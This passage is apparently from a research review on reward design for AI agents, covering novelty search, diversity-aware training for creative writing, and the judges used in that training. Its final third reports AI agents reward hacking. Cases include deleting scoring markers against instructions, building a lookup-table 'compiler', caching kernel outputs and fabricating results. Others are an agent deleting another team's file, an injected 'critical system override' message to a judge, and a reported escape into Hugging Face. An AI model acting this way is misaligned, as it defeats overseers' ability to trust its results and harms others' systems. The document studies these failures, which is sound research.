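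The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent raised the same model's Polyglot score by only about one point.

In TTT-Discover's kernel experiment, revisiting neglected solutions led to a faster kernel than usually starting from the best one so far, which also supports searching more than one branch. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore still be a good parent.

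Zhang and colleagues also found an agent that cheated. In a side experiment, they scored agents on preventing the language model from inventing the output of tools it had never run. The scoring program relied on special markers in the agents' logs. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the program could no longer detect the inventions. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when the code was visible. Variety does not protect against this, because a search that tries many unusual changes will also try unusual ways to cheat. The archive preserves every version, which helps people investigate afterwards.

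### Variety in research ideas

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied whether varied ideas make AI research agents more successful. They analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, which consists of 75 past machine learning competitions and awards medals according to how an agent's result compares with human entries. They measured variety by the Shannon entropy of the kinds of model that an agent planned to build:

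H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of plans that use each kind. Five plans for the same kind of model have an entropy of 0, a split of three, one and one gives 1.37, and five different kinds give 2.32.

Agents with more varied plans won more medals, but this may be because stronger language models both propose more varied ideas and write better code. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with one model, DeepSeek-R1, on 22 of the competitions. They removed the prompts that encouraged variety and told the agent to propose similar ideas. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with another.

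About half of the decline came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the same model, T5, and running out of time. The agents with varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to try. Variety therefore helped largely by giving agents alternatives to plans they couldn't carry out, and this benefit should shrink as agents get better at coding. The experiment also only shows that suppressing variety does harm. Rewarding an agent for more variety than usual might not improve its results.

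More recent work finds that research agents still tend towards safe ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) tested the idea-generating stages of systems that carry out whole research projects. These stages produced the most feasible ideas of all the methods tested, but one of them, from The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also produced the least original. Training can widen the range of ideas. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score for covering seven types of research from 0.738 to 0.943, equivalent to about 1.4 more types. The method swaps some of the model's actions for less familiar ones early in training, and leaving out this step lowered the score by 0.099.

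Using several agents doesn't reliably make ideas more novel or varied. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a simulated research community whose ideas scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single agent, but warns that adding agents doesn't always help. Agents that work together can also converge on similar ideas, a failure that *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies in research proposals. Keeping them apart doesn't solve this. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o's product ideas became much more alike when researchers asked for them one at a time in separate sessions, presumably because the model had no access to its earlier suggestions. People working without AI produced the most varied ideas, followed by teams in which a person chose the problem and the model proposed the solution.

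*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) points out that AI can improve each scientist's proposal while making proposals across a field more similar. A reward that compares an agent's ideas only with that agent's earlier ones can't detect this convergence.

### Choosing what counts as different

Novelty search does not score progress toward the goal, but the goal still guides how designers choose to describe behavior. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped because the task was to reach a place. When they described robots only by their distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places counted as the same. The amount of detail mattered much less, since recording 200 positions along the robot's route worked about as well as recording only the last one,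 and so did dividing the maze into a moderately fine grid.

A designer therefore has to know which differences are likely to matter, and that choice shapes the agent's behaviour as much as any other reward. An agent given a bonus for the entropy of its model types could collect the bonus by swapping one standard model for another while keeping the same idea about the data. A bonus for unusual wording would reward paraphrase. People also have to choose the features in MAP-Elites, which does not protect variety in features they leave out. If the engineer's grid has no dimension for the number of legs, a slow but promising six-legged robot will lose its cell to a faster two-legged one of the same size.

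Broad search also takes many evaluations, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note of MAP-Elites in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. Each added feature multiplies the number of cells, so three features with ten intervals each make 1,000 cells, and six make a million. That is manageable when a simulation takes milliseconds, but evaluating one Darwin Gödel Machine agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that rate, putting a single agent in each of 1,000 cells would cost at least $350,000.

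Lehman and Stanley suggest a much broader conclusion in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), that searching for a fixed objective may limit what can be achieved at all. The maze and POET's obstacle courses show that this happens in some problems, but not how common such problems are in science or engineering. The successes with language models don't support abandoning objectives either, because TTT-Discover and the Darwin Gödel Machine both use a score to judge every result. They use variety to decide which result to build on next, which lets them continue some unpromising branches without exploring every possible difference.

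## Rewarding creative writing and design

Psychologists usually call a piece of work creative if it is both original and valuable, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called the "standard definition" in 2012. Some add surprise as a third condition. Originality is easy to achieve without value, as in a page of random words, and so is value without originality, as in a competent retelling of *Cinderella*. A program can roughly measure how much a story differs from others, but the story's value depends on readers, so most designs combine a measure of difference with human preferences.

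### How preference training narrows writing

Ordinary preference training rewards a model for the kind of answer that people chose, so it covers only the value half. If one kind of story scores slightly higher than the rest, the policy with the highest average reward writes only that kind.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) asked 25 language models to answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. It compared the answers by cosine similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning that is 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas answers picked at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, and two versions of Qwen produced the same motto word for word.

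In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) attribute much of that similarity to the answers responding to the same request. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study compares models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

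Jiang and colleagues did not identify the cause. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, came closer by following one model, OLMo 32B, through successive stages of training. They had each version continue the same human stories. Human writers linger on a topic and then jump, and the researchers measured how uneven those jumps were. For *New Yorker* fiction, the model's jumps were 8% less uneven than the human ones before any training on instructions and 15% less uneven after it had learned to imitate example answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning made the jumps still more even, and neutral sentences replaced strong emotion. The change from 8% to 15% is harder to attribute to training than the later changes, because the earliest version received only the story's opening, while the later ones also received an instruction.

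The most direct evidence that rewarding preference alone can reduce diversity comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on only a preference-based reward. On one test, the average number of different answers it gave to the same request fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

Better prompts recover some variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for startling imagery or told them to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea's share of the answers the researchers could classify fell from 48% to about 34%, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

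### Giving unusual texts more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model. Training minimises the average of

loss = −δ_w × log σ( β log [π(y_w) / π₀(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l) / π₀(y_l)] )

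Here y_w is the winning text, y_l the losing one, π the policy, π₀ the model before this training, and β a constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Without δ_w this is ordinary DPO, which makes the winner more likely relative to the loser.

The new term, δ_w, is the winner's deviation, its average distance from all the other texts written for the same prompt. The researchers rescale it so that the most typical text gets 0 and the average is 1. A winner with a deviation of 2 counts twice as much as an average one, and a winner with a deviation of 0 has no effect on training. This weighting lowered quality when each prompt had only four stories. Setting a minimum deviation of 0.1 restored quality but lost some variety.

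The training data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. Upvotes determined which story in each pair was labeled as better. Evaluators then compared sets of four stories from different models.

| The new model against | Had the best story | Was more varied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| The same model with ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

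The 50% to 34% result was not statistically significant. Five of the paper's authors judged the sets without knowing which model had written each one. They read summaries instead of the stories, so the test compares plots and provides little evidence about prose.

One prompt began "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o wrote two almost identical stories about a new king's self-doubt. The new model wrote stories about a president who cannot bring himself to kill, a young bear prince, and a child whose family hunts sea spirits. The last story is original, but its connection to the prompt is hard to see.

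Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, replaced the deviation with a weighted sum:

weight = λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

Diversity is again the distance from other answers. Novelty is how unusual the spread of meanings among a text's words is, surprise is how improbable another language model finds the text, and quality is a reward model's score. The λs set how much each counts. The formula weights only texts that people had already preferred, so human judgment already accounts for their value. Using the same surprise score to reward a model's own output would be much riskier, because a random string would score very high.

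The data contained over 200,000 human responses to more than 30 psychological tests of creativity, with each response scored by at least two raters. In 320 human comparisons, the version with diversity, novelty and surprise beat GPT-4o and every other baseline, while the version that also included quality did slightly worse. The comparisons covered only four prompts, all from a sentence-completion task. The data included tests of malevolent creativity, and Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their models gave more unsafe or toxic answers, even to harmless prompts.

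### Multiplying quality by diversity

Li, Zhang and colleagues' method, DARLING, changes the reward that GRPO uses:

R = quality × diversity

A trained classifier decides whether two answers have essentially the same meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it. Suppose a model writes four stories about a lighthouse keeper. In stories A, B and C, a grieving keeper finds a letter, and in story D, the keeper secretly guides smugglers.

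| Story | Quality | Diversity | Quality × diversity | Advantage, quality alone | Advantage, quality × diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.30 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.27 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.7 | 1/3 | 0.23 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.15 | +0.25 |

Each story's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Rewarding quality alone favors A and makes the smuggling story less likely. Rewarding quality times diversity favors D and makes even the best letter story less likely.

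The smuggling story's diversity score falls as it becomes common, so it doesn't replace the letter story. If the letter stories average 0.8 for quality and the smuggling stories 0.6, a large group settles at about 57% letter stories and 43% smuggling stories, where the average reward is about 0.34 for both. Training on quality alone would push the share of letter stories towards 100%.

Multiplying the two scores gives some protection against nonsense. If D were gibberish with a quality of 0.25, A would still score higher, 0.30 to 0.25. If the scores were added, the gibberish would win, 1.25 to 1.23. But a poor story with a quality of 0.31 would beat A even under multiplication, so a designer might also want to set a minimum quality.

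Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama, Meta's open model, on 10,000 real user requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the creative writing.

| Model | Reward | Different answers | Creative writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None (before training) | 5.28 | 636 |
| 8 billion parameters | Quality | 2.08 | 659 |
| 8 billion parameters | Quality × diversity | 5.49 | 905 |
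| 70 billion parameters | None (before training) | 2.95 | 737 |
| 70 billion parameters | Quality | 2.31 | 1261 |
| 70 billion parameters | Quality × diversity | 4.26 | 1531 |

Diversity appears to have improved quality too, perhaps because the model explored more during training. But these ratings come from a language model, not readers. In the smaller model, adding the two scores after putting them on the same scale worked almost as well as multiplying them, producing 5.23 different answers. Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, cut the number to 3.35, probably because it magnifies noise.

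How the researchers measured difference mattered more. When they counted unusual four-word sequences instead of ideas, the model gave only 3.59 different answers. In mathematics, it learned to collect the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

These rewards can reinforce only the stories that a model actually writes. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) addresses this by training the model further on a varied collection of creative writing before reinforcement learning begins. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) instead taught a model to mark passages where it should write more freely, as models do before preference training. Human annotators judged its stories more creative than the ordinary model's in 70.3% of cases.

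### Comparing stories in pairs

Absolute scores for stories are hard to make consistent, so Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a judge to compare two texts. The judge writes criteria suited to the request, criticises both texts, and scores each out of 10. The program picks one attempt from each group at random as a reference. Attempts that beat it get an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1. With 16 attempts, this takes 15 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair, as Tong and colleagues did with research ideas, would take 120.

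If the reference happens to be very good or very bad, nearly every attempt gets the same advantage. The program therefore discards a group when the average is above 0.6 or below −0.6. For example, it would discard a group with 13 wins and three losses but keep one with 12 wins and four losses.

Jia and colleagues worked mainly with Chinese texts. In a human evaluation on 166 requests, the model trained this way did better than its starting point on 47, worse on 13 and equally well on 106. Against a version trained with a conventional judge that gives each text one score, it won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that chance could easily explain.

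The pairwise judge was also less accurate, agreeing with people on 57.5% of pairs of creative texts, compared with 64.7% for the conventional judge. But when the researchers trained a model from scratch with each judge, the model trained with the pairwise judge scored 3.84 on a separate measure based on human preferences, and the other model scored 2.83. Accuracy on a fixed set of texts is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will work as a reward. The training methods also differed, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap.

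### How well judges predict readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the story with more upvotes 73% of the time. Judges trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. Asking a trained judge to reason before answering lowered its accuracy to 72%.

The trained judge did much worse on new stories written by AI. The researchers generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and showed people the judge's top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories. People chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time, which is a weak result because the best and worst of 64 stories should differ widely in quality. Claude did no better than chance. A policy in training produces AI stories, so the 57% matters more to a reward designer than the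 78%.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that scores from reward models and other judges matched average human ratings less well when the raters disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. Several good stories written for the same prompt are likely to meet both conditions.

### What over-optimised judges reward

The most familiar problem is a bias toward length. In Fein and colleagues' data, the more popular story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs. They removed pairs until the more popular story was equally likely to be shorter or longer, because a judge trained without this step strongly preferred longer stories. *Diverse, not Short* similarly controls for length when selecting varied texts for training.

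Jia and colleagues' conventional judge also rewarded self-praise. The model trained on it wrote responses 45% longer than the pairwise version's, and about 22% of its output was unnecessary explanation of how well it had met the request, compared with under 5% for the pairwise version. Some responses degenerated into gibberish. The model still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public writing test, the highest score in the comparison.

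Criteria can encourage ornament in the same way. One judge prompt that Fein and colleagues tried includes "vivid descriptions and sensory details" as a criterion. Adding a simile is an easy way to appear vivid, so a model trained on that criterion could keep adding them long after a reader had tired of them.

A diversity bonus corrects only the kinds of sameness it measures. Stories can differ in wording and subject and still follow the same emotional arc. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that emotional arcs and story openings became more uniform even under training methods meant to preserve variety. It traces this to hidden preferences in the data, which training amplifies.

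Illustrated work raises a related difficulty. *FlexMUSE* (2025) describes preference training for a model that produces illustrated articles. The training treats each picture and the text beside it as one unit, assuming that the two should be close in meaning. This discourages irrelevant pictures, but pushed too far it would favour the most literal illustration, such as a photograph of a river beside the words "time is a river". Engineering design is easier in this respect because a simulator can check a bracket's strength and weight. A validity gate can then reject weak brackets before originality counts towards the reward, or MAP-Elites can keep the best bracket of each shape.

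### Whose taste counts

Upvotes are plentiful and come from people reading for pleasure, which makes them the cheapest way to collect judgments of taste. As evidence that tastes converge, Fein and colleagues also note that expert writers largely agree when they rank poems and stories, and that creative writing courses assign many of the same books. But they acknowledge that people upvote partly for social reasons and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

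Which story a crowd prefers also depends on how the designer combines its ratings. Suppose ten readers give two stories scores out of five. All ten give the first story 4, while six give the second 5 and four give it 1. The first has the higher average, 4 to 3.4, but the second would win a vote by six to four. A reward based on average ratings favours stories that nobody dislikes. Ismayilzada and colleagues went further and kept only examples on which raters fully agreed. They admit that this may hide real differences in taste.

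Experts can explain their preferences as well as vote. Professional writers and editors set out principles for each kind of writing to help train *Weaver* (2024), a family of models for writers. The developers then made worse versions of good texts and trained the models to prefer the originals. One principle is that a story's perspective should stay consistent with its outline or what came before. This suits most stories but would penalise a novelist who breaks the perspective on purpose. Expert taste may also be further than amateur taste from what models now produce. Li, Zhu and colleagues found the largest gap between human and AI writing in the professionally edited *New Yorker* stories and smaller gaps in amateur fiction.

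The remaining option is to learn the reward from one author's preferences. The average preference of many strangers is of little use to someone who wants help with a novel, and Jiang and colleagues argue that models need to adapt to individuals rather than group stereotypes. However, one author provides far less data than a forum, and a reward learned from past choices may hold the author to an old style. Fan and colleagues' method, which learns how each person weighs shared criteria, would need less data. It seems a better basis for a writing assistant than a single crowd score, which would push every user's work towards the same taste.

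## How agents exploit rewards, and what they learn from it

An agent that inserts praise for its own story into the text to win over a judge is hacking its reward in a mild way. Agents that do research or write software have hacked rewards in many other ways, which differ in how the reward fails.

| What fails | What an agent can do |
|---|---|
| The test covers too little | Memorise the tested answers, or build something that works only in the tested cases |
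| The agent can influence the measurement | Hide work from the timer, or edit the scoring program |
| The judge is open to persuasion | Describe weak results confidently, or slip the judge an instruction |
| Selection happens after the results are in | Make many attempts and report the luckiest |

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six hacks that appeared when researchers trained GPT-5 by reinforcement learning to write GPU kernels. In most of them, the program still gets its answer from the standard routine that the new kernel was supposed to replace, while the new kernel does nothing, never runs, or produces a result that the rest of the program ignores. The answers are right, so the program passes a test that checks only answers. Such a test can also miss cases where an agent solves a task with information it was not meant to have, which NIST, the US standards agency,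 calls "solution contamination".

Speed measurements are easy to exploit. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some kernels appeared to run more than 1,000 times faster because they stored their output on the first run and returned it on every later one. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents that moved work to where the timer did not record it, or delayed the calculation until timing had ended. Returning a stored output also exploits the benchmark's choice of inputs, since it works only if the same input is repeated.

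AlphaEvolve's "critical system override" message to the puzzle guards shows how easily text can steer a language model that affects the score. Written research gives agents many opportunities to do this, because making a confident claim takes less work than running an experiment. But programs graded the work in most of the studies below, so there is little evidence on how often agents persuade judges.

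Even an honest agent can report a false improvement if it selects results after the fact. If a researcher tests 20 useless variants of a method, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a significant improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

### Passing tests without a working program

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests overstates the quality of large programs. Their 30 tasks range from a small parser, about 1,500 lines long, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The "reward hacking gap" is

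Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. The gap grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. A line fitted to the 90th percentile of the gaps rises by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, although length explains only about a fifth of the variation.

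The most blatant exploit came from Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program selected the lookup version because it had the highest visible score.

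Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote a separate routine for each feature, and the routines could not work together. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, but much of it looks like unfinished engineering. Suppose a program passes all its visible tests, but each feature works in only 90% of new situations. If the failures were independent, the program would pass a hidden test that combines three features about 73% of the time, without any attempt to cheat. Less capable models also had larger gaps, which lack of skill explains at least as well as cheating does.

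Claude Opus 4.6 built a C compiler under human supervision, using tests other than SpecBench's, and the compiler had a gap of 14.5 points on SpecBench. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its own tests had never included. Nobody had optimised the compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, so the gap cannot have come from hacking them. SpecBench is good evidence that test results overstate the quality of large programs, but weaker evidence about how often agents cheat.

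### Kernels that are faster only in isolation

An earlier study by the SpecBench team, included in an appendix to the same paper, produced higher figures. Agents spent 100 steps improving each of 43 GPU kernels and 10 programming-contest solutions. A kernel's public score was its speed when run alone, and its private score was the speed of training a whole model with the kernel installed. For contest solutions, the public score used a limited set of test cases and the private score used all of them. A result counted as hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. By this measure, agents hacked in 73.8% of kernel optimisations and 46.8% of contest optimisations.

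Longer searches made the problem worse on kernels. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a public improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a private one, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher.

These rates also include honest work. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of a model's training time. Doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, and a small timing error could hide that gain. The study would then count a genuine improvement as a hack.

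Zhao and colleagues also tried a method they call retrospection, in which the model periodically reread the history of its attempts and assessed whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it concluded that it was, later prompts included the warning. The table gives the share of results that counted as hacking.

| When the model reviewed its work | Kernels | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
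| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After a new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score worked best on kernels and worst on contest problems. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Retrospection also left the scoring unchanged, so an exploit the model failed to recognise scored as high as before.

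### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) searches agents' logs for particular kinds of misconduct instead of comparing two scores. The tasks involve cleaning data, searching through logs, speeding up code and reconstructing files. Each has an honest solution, but the environment also contains shortcuts, as real test setups often do. The prompt doesn't mention cheating. A program flags six kinds of exploit, including reading leaked answers, tampering with the scoring code and skipping required steps.

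In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, while solving the task honestly takes about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the checking program, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. Models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually by describing the shortcut as efficient or practical.

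Exploit rates for the 13 models ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for R1-Zero. The most useful comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero directly by reinforcement learning, whereas V3 learned mainly by imitating examples. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association, not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because other parts of the training differed too. R1-Zero also had no training on people's preferences, which commercial assistants normally get, so its rate is a poor estimate of the rate for finished products.

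The difference between the two models is large enough to be credible even if the exact figures are off. The smaller figures are harder to trust. Thaman describes ten instances of six steps for each type of task, or 60 observations, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. Yet the paper reports V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for each type.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which took about 23 steps to solve honestly instead of 12 but had the same shortcuts.

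| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, although the increase for Claude Opus 4.5 alone could be chance. Cheating also rose sharply once a chain of tasks reached five steps. The fifth step was the first that agents had to submit without being able to check whether it was right. A low exploit rate on short, easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that agents won't cheat on a research project that lasts for days.

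The measured rate of reward hacking depends heavily on how hacking is defined. In the earlier study, Zhao and colleagues counted every improvement that failed to carry over, for whatever reason, and by that definition Claude Opus 4.5 hacked in 84% of its kernel optimisations when it did no retrospection. Thaman counted only shortcuts that left a trace in the logs and found none by the same model in the standard tasks.

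### An accidental test on a real product

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) encountered reward hacking while building a product. The program had to use an imperfect speech transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a learner had recited. Claude Code and Codex each made three attempts, working unattended and keeping any change that improved the score.

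Codex's average error was about a tenth of Claude's, largely because it had written answers for particular recordings into its program. Its three programs contained 19, 39 and 41 memorised verse numbers, and Claude's contained none. The researchers then changed four things at once, including adding a held-out test and telling the agents about it, and the memorising stopped. On the held-out recordings, Codex's new programs had an average error of 0.085 and Claude's had 0.121. Three runs each are too few to establish which agent is better, but the results suggest that Codex had cheated even though it was able to solve the problem without cheating.

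### Cheating by current models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers much newer models. It reports how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

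| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates vary widely, even between two models from Google. Since every model faced the same scenarios, the ranking is more informative than the exact rates. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. But its definition of cheating is broad and includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In Faisal's example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. That is a serious fault in an assistant, but it differs from inflating a score.

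The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, counting any action that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated at least sometimes, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI used a language model to detect the cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such a monitor by planting exploits that a program can detect with certainty. This makes known exploits easier to count, but an agent may still find others.

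Evidence from everyday use is much weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model classed 217 of them, or 6%, as reward hacking. That figure is a share of complaints, not tasks, and users are unlikely to complain about cheating they didn't notice. More serious cases also occur outside the laboratory. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

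### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and build on each other's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always fails. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

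Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures appear to come from teams that ran without intervention, so the two groups may have faced problems that differed in how easy they were to cheat on. A better-controlled experiment used prepared records and varied only the number of accepted cheats.

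| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example therefore had a large effect. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate was 44% in a team with no example to copy, far above its 7% when working alone. Vaid traced much of this kind of increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and the instructions didn't include the sentence.

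Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred agents that saw it from cheating. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method, and that rejecting it removes only the permission because agents can still see the working code.

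The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbours' code. The networks had one planted cheat and no acceptance labels. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

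These experiments show that the same model can behave very differently when it sees what others have done. They don't show how often teams of deployed agents cheat, because about 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and no code could pass every test without cheating.

### Self-improving agents that hacked less

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from AIDE², a system that rewrites the code that surrounds a language model and controls how the model searches, remembers and checks its work. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, grading each version by its hidden scores on machine learning, algorithm and agent-design tasks.

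The researchers then tested selected versions on GPU kernels, which had not been used in the grading. They counted a kernel as a hack if it was more than 2% faster when run alone but either crashed inside a real training program or kept less than half of its speedup there. The test covered 38 combinations of kernel and training program.

| Agent | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
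| After 47 rewrites | 39% |
| Final version, after 85 rewrites | 32% |
| Agent developed by engineers over two years | 39% |

The number of hacks fell from 21 (55%) to 12 (32%). The final version leads the engineers' agent by only three, which could easily be luck. If the researchers measured the gain across the whole training program, a legitimate kernel that accounts for little of the training time would also count as a hack.

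The grade did not measure hacking, but selection by hidden scores penalises programs that work only on visible cases, a closely related fault. In the final version, every code-writing prompt also includes a reminder that a private test will score the result. Either the selection or the reminder could explain the improvement, and Srikanth and colleagues did not identify the cause. The result contrasts with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent removed the markers its scorer relied on.

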